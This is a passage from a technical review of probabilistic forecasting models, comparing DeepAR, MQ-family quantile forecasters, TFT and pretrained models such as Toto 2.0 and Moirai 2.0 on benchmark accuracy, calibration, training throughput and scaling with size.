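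Toto 2.0's single-pass forecasts generally remained stable up to about 768 steps on artificial signals with several overlapping cycles. For longer forecasts, it can predict in blocks, feeding back the median of each block before predicting the next. The developers added this option because it reduces drift, so some recursion can be preferable to none at very long horizons. When they used it to forecast up to 8,192 steps of similar signals, the two largest models preserved the pattern throughout, while the smallest produced flat or noisy forecasts.

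That test compared the shape of the forecasts with the true signal and didn't assess the width of their intervals. Feeding back medians discards uncertainty, so good results on shape don't imply good intervals. *Toto 2.0* acknowledges that classical methods still widen their intervals more appropriately with the horizon when their model suits the data. Toto 2.0 outputs quantiles instead of sampling, so unlike its predecessor, it doesn't produce sample paths.

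### Calibration under repeated decoding

Adler and colleagues measured how feeding forecasts back into a model affects calibration. They used Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM and Moirai 2.0 to forecast 256 steps ahead on four datasets, varying the number of steps predicted per pass. A forecast needs 15 rounds of feedback at 16 steps per pass, but only one at 128. They compared Moirai 2.0's method, which branches into nine histories, with a trajectory method like the first Toto's, which builds 100 separate paths from random draws.

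All the recursive forecasts were overconfident, and shorter blocks made this worse. With branching and blocks of 16 or 32 steps, coverage was often at least 15 percentage points too low, averaged over the 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% intervals. The trajectory method was generally better calibrated at the same block length. TiRex and YingLong, which covered all 256 steps without feedback, tended to be better calibrated still and weren't significantly over- or underconfident. They are different models, though, so comparing block lengths within one model gives clearer evidence that repeated feedback harms calibration.

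These results don't contradict the experience of Salinas and colleagues, because DeepAR draws each value from a complete distribution and feeds it back one step at a time. The models in this test were trained to output nine quantiles. Adler and colleagues sampled from these models by interpolating between the quantiles, which leaves the top and bottom tenths of the distribution undefined. Some of the overconfidence may therefore come from the missing tails rather than from recursion.

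Another weakness of the trajectory method is that it draws every step within a block independently, so the model's next input lacks the dependence between steps that real data would have. Suppose the main uncertainty is the overall level of demand, so that all 64 steps in a block will be above or below the forecast together, with a standard deviation of 20 units. The block's average should then also have a standard deviation of 20. With 64 independent draws, it is only 20/√64 = 2.5, so the level from which the next block is forecast varies far too little across trajectories.

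Perez-Diaz and colleagues point out that this study measured calibration only at individual steps. The trajectory method's better scores therefore don't show that totals computed from its paths are calibrated. A retailer who needs the P90 of demand between two deliveries would have to check that forecast against past totals, as Salinas and colleagues did with their nine-week sums.

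## DeepAR and quantile forecasters on shared benchmarks

The 2017 Amazon test used a stand-in for DeepAR. Eisenach and colleagues provide more direct evidence by comparing six forecasters, including DeepAR itself, on four public datasets.

### Four public tasks

Lim and colleagues chose the tasks to evaluate the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT):

- Electricity is the hourly consumption of 370 customers, forecast 24 hours ahead from the past week.
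- Traffic is the hourly lane occupancy on roads in the San Francisco area, with the same look-back and horizon.
- Retail is the daily sales of about 135,000 product–store pairs at Favorita, a grocery chain in Ecuador. Models forecast 30 days ahead from 90 days of history, using promotions, holidays, store transactions and the oil price.
- Volatility is the daily volatility of 31 stock indices, forecast five trading days ahead from the past year.

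The score is twice the total quantile loss divided by the sum of the absolute observed values. At P50, this equals the total absolute error divided by that sum, so a score of 0.075 on electricity means the absolute errors add up to 7.5% of total consumption. For retail and volatility, the models forecast logarithms, so those scores are not percentages of units sold or of volatility.

| | DeepAR | ConvTrans | MQ-RNN | MQ-CNN | TFT | MQTransformer |
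|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, P50 | 0.075 | 0.059 | 0.077 | 0.076 | 0.055 | 0.057 |
| Electricity, P90 | 0.040 | 0.034 | 0.036 | 0.035 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| Retail, P50 | 0.574 | 0.429 | 0.379 | 0.269 | 0.354 | 0.256 |
| Retail, P90 | 0.230 | 0.192 | 0.152 | 0.118 | 0.147 | 0.106 |
| Volatility, P50 | 0.050 | 0.047 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| Volatility, P90 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.021 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.019 |
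| Traffic, P50 | 0.161 | 0.122 | 0.117 | 0.115 | 0.095 | 0.101 |
| Traffic, P90 | 0.099 | 0.081 | 0.082 | 0.077 | 0.070 | 0.068 |

DeepAR is last, or tied for last, in every row except the first. There it is slightly ahead of both MQ-RNN and MQ-CNN.

### Where the scores came from

Eisenach and colleagues ran only MQ-CNN and MQTransformer. They took the other four columns from Lim and colleagues, who had copied the electricity and traffic scores for DeepAR and ConvTrans from *Enhancing the Locality and Breaking the Memory Bottleneck of Transformer* (2019), which introduced ConvTrans. DeepAR's scores in that paper came from an earlier paper on a rival model, DeepState. DeepAR's lead of 0.002 over MQ-RNN is therefore a difference between runs by two separate groups.

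Lim and colleagues tuned the models they trained by random search over hyperparameters, with 240 trials per model for volatility and 60 for the other tasks. They tuned DeepAR and ConvTrans this way only on retail and volatility. Eisenach and colleagues tuned only the hidden size and learning rate of their two models. They also trained both on about 20 million retail windows, compared with 450,000 for the other models.

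The electricity and traffic results each cover a single test week, and the retail result covers one 30-day period, roughly January 2016. The table has no margins of error. Differences of a few percent between models could easily reverse in another test period.

### A recursive parametric model with attention

Like DeepAR, ConvTrans forecasts recursively and outputs distribution parameters, but it uses attention instead of a recurrent network. It computes queries and keys from several neighbouring time steps, so it can match the local shape of a series as well as single values.

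On electricity, ConvTrans's P50 loss is 23% below MQ-RNN's, and its P90 loss is also lower. On traffic, the two models' losses are almost equal. ConvTrans, like DeepAR, uses recursive decoding and a parametric output, so these can't be the main reasons for DeepAR's weak traffic scores. On retail, ConvTrans closes about three quarters of the gap between DeepAR and MQ-RNN at P50 and half of it at P90.

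Lim and colleagues explain the traffic results differently. More than 90% of the occupancy rates are between 0 and 0.1, and the rest are spread evenly up to 1, so they argue that a Gaussian fits badly and quantile regression has the advantage. But those figures pool all roads and hours. The distribution for one road at a known hour may be much less skewed, and ConvTrans, which has no quantile outputs, nearly matches MQ-RNN.

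The ConvTrans paper also tested memory directly, on artificial series. Each series began with two short waves of random height, followed by an irrelevant stretch of varying length and a final wave as high as the taller of the first two. DeepAR and a standard transformer both forecast the final wave well when it came immediately after the first two. Once the history reached 96 steps, DeepAR's accuracy dropped sharply, while the transformer remained accurate up to 192 steps.

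The researchers tried DeepAR with hidden states of 20 to 200 numbers. The forecast depends on only one height from the distant past, so the size of the state can't have been the obstacle. The result is strong evidence for the part of the bottleneck argument that concerns learning, because both models forecast recursively and neither outputs quantiles.

On real data, ConvTrans's advantage over DeepAR varied widely. Its P50 loss was less than 1% lower for 30-day wind power forecasts, but 40% lower for traffic recorded every 20 minutes.

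*Enhancing the Locality and Breaking the Memory Bottleneck of Transformer* also reports week-long forecasts, for which DeepAR has to feed its own samples back in as inputs over 168 hourly steps. DeepAR's P50 loss was 0.082 on electricity and 0.179 on traffic, 9% and 11% higher than for its one-day forecasts. Any forecaster loses some accuracy at longer horizons, so the error that accumulates from feeding samples back in explains at most part of these increases.

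### Why DeepAR did so badly on retail

The gap between DeepAR and MQ-RNN is widest on retail, where MQ-RNN's loss is 34% lower at both quantiles. The test put DeepAR at a disadvantage in two ways that have little to do with quantile loss.

A recursive model such as DeepAR needs a value for every input on every future day, including inputs that nobody knows in advance. Lim and colleagues filled in the unknown values with the last available one. If the history ended on a busy Saturday, DeepAR received that Saturday's transaction count for each of the next 30 days. The direct models used only past values of these inputs. A network trained on real transaction counts is likely to rely on them, so frozen counts may do more harm than leaving the input out. Lim and colleagues link ConvTrans's poorer results on retail and volatility to this problem. They did not test DeepAR without the affected inputs,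 which would have been a fairer baseline.

The other is the choice of distribution. Neither test used the negative binomial, which DeepAR's developers chose for retail demand. The negative binomial describes counts, and the logarithm of sales is not a count. Lim and colleagues describe DeepAR as a model with Gaussian outputs, so the retail comparison probably used a Gaussian for log sales, much as Wen and colleagues' Amazon experiment did.

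MQ-CNN's score is another reason for caution. Its retail P50 loss is 29% below MQ-RNN's, although both models output quantiles directly and share the same decoder design. They differ in their encoders, the amount of training data and who ran them. Together, these differences changed the retail loss almost as much as switching from DeepAR to MQ-RNN.

Lim and colleagues also tested a plain sequence-to-sequence forecaster, another of the simpler direct models, and its P50 loss was lower than MQ-RNN's on both electricity (0.067) and traffic (0.105).

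Eisenach and colleagues report that MQTransformer improves on TFT by 38% on retail. That figure is how far TFT's loss (0.354) exceeds MQTransformer's (0.256), which is equivalent to a 28% reduction in loss. Lim and colleagues had used the same convention, giving each competitor's loss as a percentage above TFT's. Similarly, MQTransformer's reported 11% gain over MQ-CNN at P90 is a 10% reduction in loss.

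### The 2014 electricity competition

In 2017, Wen and colleagues also tested MQ-RNN on two problems from the 2014 Global Energy Forecasting Competition. One was to forecast electricity prices in one zone for the next 24 hours, given forecasts of the load. The other was to forecast a US utility's hourly load for a month, with only the calendar known in advance. The score was the quantile loss summed over 99 percentiles and averaged over 12 forecast dates.

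| | MQ-RNN | Winner | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 2.63 | 2.72 | 2.73 | 2.82 |
| Load | 7.43 | 7.45 | 7.51 | 7.83 |

MQ-RNN would have won both contests, by 3% on price and 0.3% on load. For each forecast date, Wen and colleagues trained a new network using only earlier data, so the network itself had no access to the outcomes.

Results obtained after a competition are weaker evidence than entries made during it. The original competitors had to commit to their forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes, whereas Wen and colleagues could calculate their score, compare it with the winner's and change the settings. They say they did little tuning and settled on "intuitive first few tries", but picking the best of even a few tries could produce a 0.3% lead. It is less likely to explain their 3% lead on price.

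"A Multi-Horizon Quantile Recurrent Forecaster" leaves out the competition's wind and solar power problems because the electricity problems better matched the task MQ-RNN was designed for. The results show that MQ-RNN could compete with specialised methods on a single long series. DeepAR was not among the models compared, so the results don't show how it would have performed.

### DeepAR under a common protocol

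Two later benchmarks tested DeepAR and TFT alongside many other models. *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) used 97 combinations of dataset, frequency and horizon, and allowed each deep learning model 15 tuning trials for each combination. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 models on 100 tasks, 46 of which include extra inputs such as promotions or weather.

Neither benchmark includes MQ-RNN or MQ-CNN, so TFT is the closest available representative of direct quantile forecasters. The table gives average losses relative to a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the values from the previous season. Lower is better, and 1 means no improvement.

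| | GIFT-Eval | fev-bench |
|---|---|---|
| DeepAR | 0.969 | 0.709 |
| TFT | 0.596 | 0.678 |
| PatchTST | 0.563 | 0.699 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 0.811 | 0.787 |

DeepAR's loss is 63% higher than TFT's on GIFT-Eval but only 5% higher on fev-bench.

A minority of very bad results probably accounts for much of DeepAR's poor average on GIFT-Eval. Its average rank was 11.8, close to the 11.6 of TiDE, the feed-forward direct forecaster. But DeepAR's relative loss was 0.969 and TiDE's was 0.766, so DeepAR must have done much worse on some tasks. Its loss was 37% higher than the seasonal naive forecast's on energy data and 41% higher on economic and financial data.

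DeepAR's training also failed on three fev-bench tasks. Shchur and colleagues replaced the missing forecasts with seasonal naive ones, which limits how much such a failure can worsen the average. Leaving out those three tasks would lower DeepAR's relative loss only slightly, from 0.709 to about 0.70. Shchur and colleagues also retrained the deep learning models before each test period, so the models always learned from recent data.

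The benchmarks also differ in scoring. GIFT-Eval adds up errors in the original units, so series with large values dominate a dataset's result. Shchur and colleagues first scale each series by its typical seasonal change, which gives series with small values more influence.

Forecast length may also contribute. The longest horizon is 288 steps on fev-bench and 900 on GIFT-Eval. GIFT-Eval's medium and long tasks use the same series, with horizons ten and fifteen times the short tasks' horizons. DeepAR's loss was 1.6 times TFT's on the medium tasks and 2.1 times on the long tasks, as expected if errors accumulate in recursive forecasts.

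However, Aksu and colleagues attribute the weak longer forecasts of TimesFM and the first Chronos models to the same mechanism. Their results only partly support this, because both fell well behind PatchTST as horizons went from short to medium, but no further behind at long ones.

### Where parametric models win

Sales is DeepAR's best domain on GIFT-Eval. Its relative loss there is 0.368, close to TFT's 0.364, which is the lowest of any model, and its average rank is better than TFT's. The domain has only four tasks, so the order of the two models means little, but the results show nothing like the gap in the Favorita test, where DeepAR's P50 loss was 62% above TFT's. GIFT-Eval supplies no promotions, transactions or other extra inputs, so the contrast fits the suspicion that DeepAR lost on Favorita largely because of how the test handled its inputs. Without those inputs, GIFT-Eval also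 can't measure how well either model uses a promotion calendar.

DeepAR was the best model on two of the 97 GIFT-Eval tasks and second best on five, while TFT was best on eleven. The large version of the first Moirai model, which outputs a mixture of distributions, was among the top two on 24 tasks, more than any other model. Its overall loss of 0.593 was marginally below TFT's 0.596, but Aksu and colleagues warn that Moirai's public training data partly overlap with the benchmark. PatchTST, a transformer that reads the series in patches, had the lowest overall loss. However, Aksu and colleagues added probabilistic outputs to models that lacked them, so PatchTST's result doesn't clearly favour either quantile or parametric outputs.

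The strongest parametric model on fev-bench is the first version of Toto, which outputs a mixture of Student's t distributions. On the 90 tasks that none of the compared models had trained on, Toto's loss was 41.4% lower than the seasonal naive forecast's. Among the quantile models, Chronos-Bolt's loss was 39.3% lower than the seasonal naive forecast's, and TiRex's and TimesFM-2.5's were about 43% lower. These differences between Toto and the quantile models are much smaller than the gap of 9 percentage points between Toto and TFT, which was trained from scratch on each task.

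DeepAR's recursive network can also outperform MQ-CNN when both use the same output layer. With the incremental output layer of Park and colleagues, its loss on electricity data was 13% lower than MQ-CNN's. The results in the TFT paper may understate MQ-CNN's performance on retail data. MQ-CNN's P50 loss on Favorita was 24% lower than TFT's, and MQ-CNN was also ahead overall in one region in the retail tests of Zhao and colleagues.

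### DeepAR's position in 2025 and 2026

DeepAR is no longer close to the most accurate forecasters. On fev-bench, it won 44% of its comparisons with other models and ranked 13th of 21 models by this measure. TFT won 51%, and Chronos-2, which ranked first, won 91%. Chronos-2's average loss was 26% below DeepAR's, even though DeepAR had trained on each task and Chronos-2 had not.

DeepAR had a lower average loss than ARIMA, gradient-boosted trees and an ensemble of statistical methods. For point forecasts, however, both tree-based models, CatBoost and LightGBM, were more accurate than DeepAR and TFT. Like DeepAR, the tree-based models forecast recursively.

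Recurrence can't fully explain DeepAR's ranking, because TiRex is also recurrent and came second. TiRex differs from DeepAR in its design, its quantile outputs and, above all, its pretraining. The eight leading models on fev-bench were all pretrained, and they include both quantile and parametric forecasters.

Shchur and colleagues also tested Chronos-2 with and without extra inputs. On the 42 tasks with inputs that vary over time, its loss was 47.0% below that of the seasonal naive forecast when it used them and 40.9% below when it didn't. This 6.1-point difference is about twice the one between TFT and DeepAR on the full benchmark. A retailer with a promotion calendar may therefore gain more by choosing a model that can use it than by choosing between TFT and DeepAR.

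Newer models have since pushed DeepAR further down the rankings. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports a September 2026 fev-bench leaderboard of 29 methods, with TimesFM-3, two versions of Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and Toto 2.0 in the top five places. TabPFN-3.5 came sixth, although it is a general model for tabular data with no additional training on time series. Chronos-2 and Toto 2.0 output quantiles, as did the predecessors of TimesFM-3 and TiRex-2.

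## How training cost, inference cost and accuracy scale

When Eisenach and colleagues wrote that recurrent decoders scale less well than the MQ family, they mainly meant training throughput. Scaling can also refer to how the cost of a forecast grows with the horizon, or how much accuracy improves with more data or more parameters. A model can scale well in one of these senses and badly in another. DeepAR, for example, trains efficiently, but longer horizons take more computation because it has to forecast one step at a time.

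### One encoder pass, a forecast from every step

The MQ models owe their throughput to forking-sequences. Take a series of 100 steps and a model that forecasts 12 steps ahead. One training pass works like this:

1. The encoder reads the series once, in 100 updates, and keeps every state from h_1 to h_100.
2. The decoder turns each state into a 12-step forecast, using the same weights each time. This gives 100 forecasts, each based only on the data up to its own creation time.
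3. The loss compares the forecasts with what happened. The first 88 have all 12 outcomes available and the last 12 have between 11 and none, so the pass scores 1,122 predicted values.
4. Training averages these losses and updates the weights once.

Window sampling would score 12 values in the same pass, all from one forecast creation time. A recurrent encoder would need 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 updates, instead of 100, to produce all 100 forecasts separately.

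In this method, h_t must contain nothing from after step t. An encoder that reads the series in both directions would leak future values into the forecasts. Dividing a series by its overall average would also leak them, because that average includes later sales. Moirai 2.0 also scores predictions throughout a series. To keep later values out of the scale, Liu and colleagues compute it from the first 30% of each series and train on the rest.

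*Forking-Sequences* derives how the encoder's computation grows with the number of steps T when the model forecasts at every step. The table leaves out constant factors. L is the window length, and S4 is a state-space encoder, which computes a linear recurrence as one long convolution.

| Encoder | Forking-sequences | Separate windows of length L | Separate passes over all history |
|---|---|---|---|
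| Recurrent or convolutional | T | T · L | T² |
| Attention | T² | T · L² | T³ |
| State-space (S4) | T log T | T · L log L | T² log T |

The saving applies to training and back-testing, where a model has to forecast from many past dates. A retailer who only needs this week's forecast saves no computation, because both schemes run the encoder over the history once.

Forking-sequences also doesn't reduce the decoder's work, since the decoder still produces every forecast. For a forecast from every week of three years of weekly sales, with 52 horizons and three quantiles, it outputs 24,336 numbers, compared with 156 for a single forecast. *Forking-Sequences* lists memory use on long, high-frequency series as a limitation.

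### How much 100 overlapping forecasts are worth

Training estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, so the estimate is noisy. Averaging over many creation times reduces the noise. If γ(b) is the covariance between the gradients from two forecasts created b steps apart, the variance of the average over T forecasts is

(1/T) · Σ_b (1 − |b|/T) · γ(b), with b running from −M to M.

This falls as 1/T if the gradients have the same mean and covariance structure throughout the series and gradients more than M steps apart are uncorrelated.

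The reduction can still be much smaller than a factor of T, because neighbouring forecasts share most of their outcomes. In the 100-step example, consecutive forecasts share 11 of their 12 outcomes. If the correlation between two gradients equals the fraction of outcomes their forecasts share, the formula gives a variance of 11.5% of a single forecast's, so the 100 forecasts reduce variance about as much as nine independent ones would. For the retailer's 156 weeks and 52 horizons, the same calculation gives 30%, or the equivalent of between three and four independent forecasts.

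The second assumption also fails if part of the gradient depends on the product and not on the week. A product that responds unusually strongly to discounts shifts the gradient the same way in every forecast. Removing that shift requires a batch with more products, because averaging over the product's own history leaves it in place. *Forking-Sequences* notes that window-sampling can reduce variance by the same amount with larger batches, but that this takes more computation.

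### Forking-sequences against window-sampling on 16 datasets

*Forking-Sequences* kept the MQ design fixed and changed only the encoder and the training scheme. It used more than 100,000 series from the M1, M3, M4 and Tourism forecasting competitions and averaged each result over five runs. The table gives the median change across 16 datasets when forking-sequences replaces window-sampling. Negative numbers are improvements.

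| Encoder | Scaled CRPS | Coverage error | Excess volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent | −46.2% | −66.3% | +43.6% |
| LSTM | −49.3% | −61.3% | +75.1% |
| Convolutional | −28.6% | −61.5% | −35.1% |
| Transformer | −24.7% | −43.9% | +11.7% |
| State-space (S4) | −6.4% | −17.6% | −2.8% |

Coverage error is the average gap between the stated and actual coverage of the prediction intervals. Forking-sequences improved median accuracy and calibration for every encoder, but the state-space encoder's CRPS got worse on four of the 16 datasets.

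Forking-sequences produced the largest gains in models that had performed very poorly without it. On the monthly M4 series, it cut the LSTM's scaled CRPS from 0.304 to 0.110, but the classical method of automatic exponential smoothing (ETS) scored 0.097. On the monthly M1 series, the LSTM's score was more than four times that of ETS even with forking-sequences. Both recurrent encoders also still had worse median scores than ETS and ARIMA. The gain was more useful for the convolutional encoder, whose score on monthly M4 fell from 0.129 to 0.088, better than that of ETS.

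All models were trained for at most 45,000 updates, with batches of 4, 8 or 16 series. At equal batch sizes, a forking-sequences model was therefore trained on far more forecasts than a window-sampling model, perhaps a hundred times as many on series of about 100 time steps. The comparison shows how much a model learns in a given number of updates, but not whether window-sampling would reach the same accuracy with longer training or larger batches.

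*Forking-Sequences* calculates excess volatility, the last column of the table, as the size of a revision minus the accuracy it gained:

EV = L_q(ŷ_2, ŷ_1) − [L_q(y, ŷ_1) − L_q(y, ŷ_2)],

where ŷ_1 is the earlier forecast, ŷ_2 the revised one and y the outcome. Suppose demand turns out to be 50 units and the first P50 forecast was 60. Revising it to 55 gives 2.5 − 2.5 = 0, because the whole revision was an improvement. Revising it to 40 gives 10 − 0 = 10, because the forecast moved by 20 units and was no more accurate afterwards.

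Forecast revisions became more volatile with the recurrent and Transformer encoders. For the recurrent encoders, this is partly because the window-sampling models had learned so little that their forecasts hardly responded to new data. On quarterly tourism data, for example, the window-sampling LSTM had less than a twentieth of the excess volatility of ETS but nine times its CRPS. This explanation is weaker for the Transformer, whose window-sampling version was usually much closer to the classical methods.

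Because a forking-sequences model produces its earlier forecasts in the same pass as the latest one, it can average them with little extra compute. Exponential smoothing over successive forecasts for the same date, with a weight of 0.9 on the newest, reduced median excess volatility by 10% to 13% without harming accuracy. With this smoothing, the LSTM's revisions were still 52% more volatile than those of its window-sampling version. The same smoothing reduced volatility by about 10% for Chronos-2, Toto 2.0 and TimesFM, so the benefit doesn't depend on how the model was trained. In Amazon's forecasting system, a model with this kind of averaging led to 75% fewer audits of forecast revisions.

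### DeepAR already learns from every step

*Forking-Sequences* lists DeepAR among the models that use window-sampling, but DeepAR doesn't waste most of each window as a direct model would. On Amazon's weekly data, Salinas and colleagues used windows of 104 weeks, half history and half forecast period. The loss covers both halves, so one pass of 104 recurrent updates gives 104 scored predictions. They drew 2 million windows from 534,884 products, fewer than four per product on average.

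*Forking-Sequences* compares the benefits of its scheme to those of teacher forcing, which means training on observed values, as DeepAR does. Direct models trained on windows, such as the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT), have few scored forecasts per pass. Forking-sequences solves this problem, but it gives the MQ models no comparable advantage over DeepAR.

DeepAR and MQ-RNN still differ in how far ahead they are trained to predict. Each of DeepAR's 104 predictions is for one week ahead. In MQ-RNN, one week's sales can serve as the outcome for up to 52 forecasts, made one to 52 weeks earlier. This adds no new sales data, but it trains the network directly on long horizons, which DeepAR reaches only by repeated sampling.

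Pretrained forecasters now use the same principle. The first Moirai model was trained to predict a hidden stretch of random length in each series, and only that stretch counted towards the loss. A decoder-only model such as Moirai 2.0 predicts what follows each patch, so a series of T patches gives T − 1 losses. Liu and colleagues expected this to use the data much more efficiently, but switching to this architecture alone barely changed the CRPS in their tests. After 100,000 training steps, the number of losses per pass may no longer have limited the model.

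### Twenty million trajectories in five minutes

Eisenach and colleagues timed MQTransformer and TFT on the Favorita grocery data, with one V100 GPU each. A trajectory here is one series up to one forecast creation time, plus the 30 days to forecast.

| | MQTransformer | TFT |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories per epoch | 20 million | 450,000 |
| Minutes per epoch | 5 | 13 |
| Trajectories per minute | 4 million | 35,000 |
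| Epochs to lowest validation error | 5 | 6 |
| Minutes to lowest validation error | 25 | 78 |

MQTransformer's throughput was about 115 times TFT's. This is two orders of magnitude, although Eisenach and colleagues write "several" in their introduction. They attribute some of the difference in throughput to the two models running on different deep learning frameworks. The time needed to reach the best model differed by a factor of only three.

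Most of the throughput probably comes from forking-sequences rather than a faster network. The data contain about 135,000 series, so 20 million trajectories is about 148 per series. If MQTransformer processed each series once per epoch, its throughput was about 27,000 series a minute, compared with 35,000 windows a minute for TFT. MQTransformer's series were longer than TFT's 120-day windows, so it was faster per time step, but by a factor closer to two than to 115.

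TFT could be trained with forking-sequences, but its recurrent decoder would add computation. The decoder would have to run through 30 days from each creation time, or 4,440 updates for 148 creation times, although all 148 could run in parallel. The objection that TFT scales badly therefore applies more to its original training method than to recurrence itself.

### What the extra trajectories added

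In the Favorita comparison in the previous section, MQTransformer had an advantage in training data as well as in design. Eisenach and colleagues controlled for the data advantage by retraining the same architecture without forking-sequences on 450,000 trajectories, sampled as for TFT.

| | Trajectories | P50 loss | P90 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 450,000 | 0.354 | 0.147 |
| MQTransformer, control | 450,000 | 0.2645 | 0.109 |
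| MQTransformer | 20 million | 0.256 | 0.106 |
| MQ-CNN | 20 million | 0.269 | 0.118 |

Training MQTransformer with forking-sequences on 44 times as many trajectories lowered its loss by about 3% at both P50 and P90. That reduction accounts for only 9% of its lead over TFT at P50 and 7% at P90, so the rest must come from other differences between the models. The MQTransformer trained on fewer trajectories also has a slightly lower loss than MQ-CNN, which trained on all 20 million.

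The gain is small partly because the extra windows contain little new information. The 450,000 windows average more than three per series, and each covers 120 days of an 11-month training period, so they already include much of the available sales history. The other 19.5 million mostly repeat the same sales with different creation dates.

This also helps explain why forking-sequences looked so much better on the competition data, where every model was trained with small batches for a fixed number of updates. On Favorita, training ran for up to 100 epochs or until validation error stopped improving. A scheme that mainly speeds up learning would show large gains in the first setting and small ones in the second. The encoders and datasets also differ, so a direct test would have to train both schemes to convergence on the same data.

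New data seem to help more when they differ from what the model has already seen. In *Scaling-laws for Large Time-series Models*, Edwards, Alvey and colleagues (2024) varied the amount of pretraining data over four orders of magnitude for a model of about 20 million parameters. Accuracy improved steadily with more data when they kept the proportions of their 38 sources fixed, but they found no clear relationship between accuracy and the amount of data when they shrank the data in ways that changed the mix.

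### The cost of a forecast

To forecast 52 weeks for one product, DeepAR first processes the history, then runs its network 52 times for each of 200 sample paths, or 10,400 times in total. A GPU can run the paths in parallel, so the waiting time depends mainly on the 52 sequential steps. MQ-RNN also processes the history step by step, but then computes all 52 weeks together. Doubling the horizon therefore doubles DeepAR's sequential decoding steps but adds none to MQ-RNN's.

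This amount of computation is practical for a weekly retail forecast. Salinas and colleagues trained DeepAR and produced forecasts for all 534,884 products in 10 hours on a 2017 cloud machine with one GPU. Speed matters more in applications such as server monitoring, where new readings may arrive every ten seconds.

Pretrained forecasters need fewer sequential passes because they predict whole patches. The first Toto model needed up to 16 passes to forecast 1,024 time steps, and Toto 2.0 can do it in one. *Toto 2.0* reports that this made every new model faster than the old one at this horizon, even the largest, which has 2.5 billion parameters compared with the old model's 151 million. The 313-million-parameter version took about as long as Chronos-2, which has 120 million. At 4,096 time steps, the largest Toto 2.0 model, run in a single pass, was faster than Chronos-2, but forecasts of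 that length are more stable when made in blocks, which requires more sequential passes.

Recursive transformers can also avoid repeating work by using a key–value cache, which stores the keys and values that attention has already computed, so each new round processes only the new patches. In Liu and colleagues' tests of Moirai 2.0 with about 10,000 steps of history, caching made a 1,000-step forecast up to 4 times faster and a 10,000-step forecast up to 17 times faster.

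The number of parameters in a model does not predict its speed well. In a timing test on 12 tasks, Moirai 2.0 was about 30 times smaller than the largest first-generation Moirai but only twice as fast. Granite-FlowState-R1 was smaller and more accurate than Moirai 2.0 but took about three times as long. Kairos-50M was the fastest model tested, although it has nearly five times as many parameters as Moirai 2.0.

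A user who cares about both speed and accuracy can rule out any model that another model beats on both. The remaining models form the Pareto front. Borchert, Salinas and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Objective Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, used results from 13 forecasting methods on 44 datasets to predict which models would be on this front for a new dataset, without training them all.

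### Scaling laws for models with parametric heads

A scaling law describes how a model's loss falls as its parameters, training data or computation increase. The usual form is a power law,

loss = (A / A_0)^(−B),

where A is the quantity that grows, and A_0 and B are constants fitted to the results. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope −B.

A forecaster with a parametric head can keep improving with size, at least up to 100 million parameters. Edwards and colleagues trained decoder-only transformers to output the parameters of a single Student's t distribution, maximizing its likelihood on about 8 billion data points. As the models grew from about 1,000 to 100 million parameters, squared error, CRPS and log-likelihood all improved roughly as power laws. Training was much more stable with the Student's t head than with a Gaussian head or squared error.

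These laws describe only one-step prediction. Edwards and colleagues expect better one-step predictions to reduce the errors that accumulate in longer recursive forecasts, and they give examples in which larger models produced more coherent forecasts. They didn't fit a scaling law for longer horizons.

*Towards Neural Scaling Laws for Time Series Foundation Models* (2024) reports power laws for transformers over a similar range, up to 100 million parameters, on data both like and unlike the training data. The models were scored partly by negative log-likelihood, which requires a model to output probabilities, so they can't have had plain quantile heads. *Lag-Llama* (2023), an early pretrained forecaster, uses a single Student's t head, which its developers chose for simplicity. They expected more expressive distributions to make training harder.

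### Toto 2.0 from 4 million to 2.5 billion parameters

Datadog's experience with Toto supports that expectation. The first Toto model used a mixture of Student's t distributions as its output. This became unstable when the developers trained larger models on broader data, partly because of the variance term in its normalisation, so they replaced it with a quantile head.

*Toto 2.0* also switched the optimiser from AdamW to NorMuon. AdamW adjusts the step size for each weight according to how much its gradient varies. *Toto 2.0* suggests that the quantile loss leaves little variation to adjust for, because its gradient is the same for small and large misses. NorMuon treats a layer's weights as a matrix, rescales each update to have similar strength in every direction, and then evens out the size of the update across neurons.

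The developers' explanation for AdamW's weakness is plausible but incomplete, and they offer it only as one possibility. The gradient on a weight combines the gradients from nine quantiles and many time steps, and this combined gradient does reflect the size of the error. If a P50 forecast is slightly too low, a little over half of the outcomes push it up, and if it is far too low, nearly all of them do.

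A third change, the use of a method called u-μP, may matter as much for scaling. The best learning rate normally shifts with the width of a network, sometimes by a factor of ten, so settings that suit a small model can make a large one perform worse than it could. u-μP rescales the weights and updates so that the best learning rate stays the same at every width. The developers tuned the settings on a model with 10 million parameters and applied them to all five sizes.

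The table shows the results on BOOM, Datadog's benchmark of server and software metrics. The rank is a model's average position by CRPS among the models compared, so lower is better.

| Parameters | Training data points | Average CRPS rank on BOOM |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 3.40 trillion | 7.17 |
| 22 million | 3.40 trillion | 5.53 |
| 313 million | 5.04 trillion | 4.26 |
| 1 billion | 5.04 trillion | 3.96 |
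| 2.5 billion | 5.04 trillion | 3.88 |

Each model outperformed the next smaller one, except on TIME, a benchmark built from new datasets, where the 313-million-parameter model ranked ahead of the 1-billion-parameter model. On GIFT-Eval, the average rank improved from 26.8 at 22 million parameters to 21.4, 21.1 and 20.3 at the three largest sizes.

Most of the improvement on BOOM had come by the time the models reached 313 million parameters. The next eightfold increase in size improved the rank by only 0.38, though ranks don't measure how far apart the models' errors are. The three larger models trained on 48% more data than the two smaller ones, so part of the improvement between 22 million and 313 million parameters may come from longer training, although the smaller models had already stopped improving.

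The new training recipe had a larger effect than size alone. The 22-million-parameter Toto 2.0 ranked ahead of the first Toto on both benchmarks, though it has only about a seventh as many parameters.

### Moirai 2.0 got worse with size

Liu and colleagues trained Moirai 2.0, which has the same kind of quantile head, in three sizes and scored them on GIFT-Eval, relative to a seasonal naive forecast:

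| Parameters | MASE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 11.4 million | 0.728 | 0.516 |
| 87.1 million | 0.732 | 0.525 |
| 305 million | 0.743 | 0.530 |

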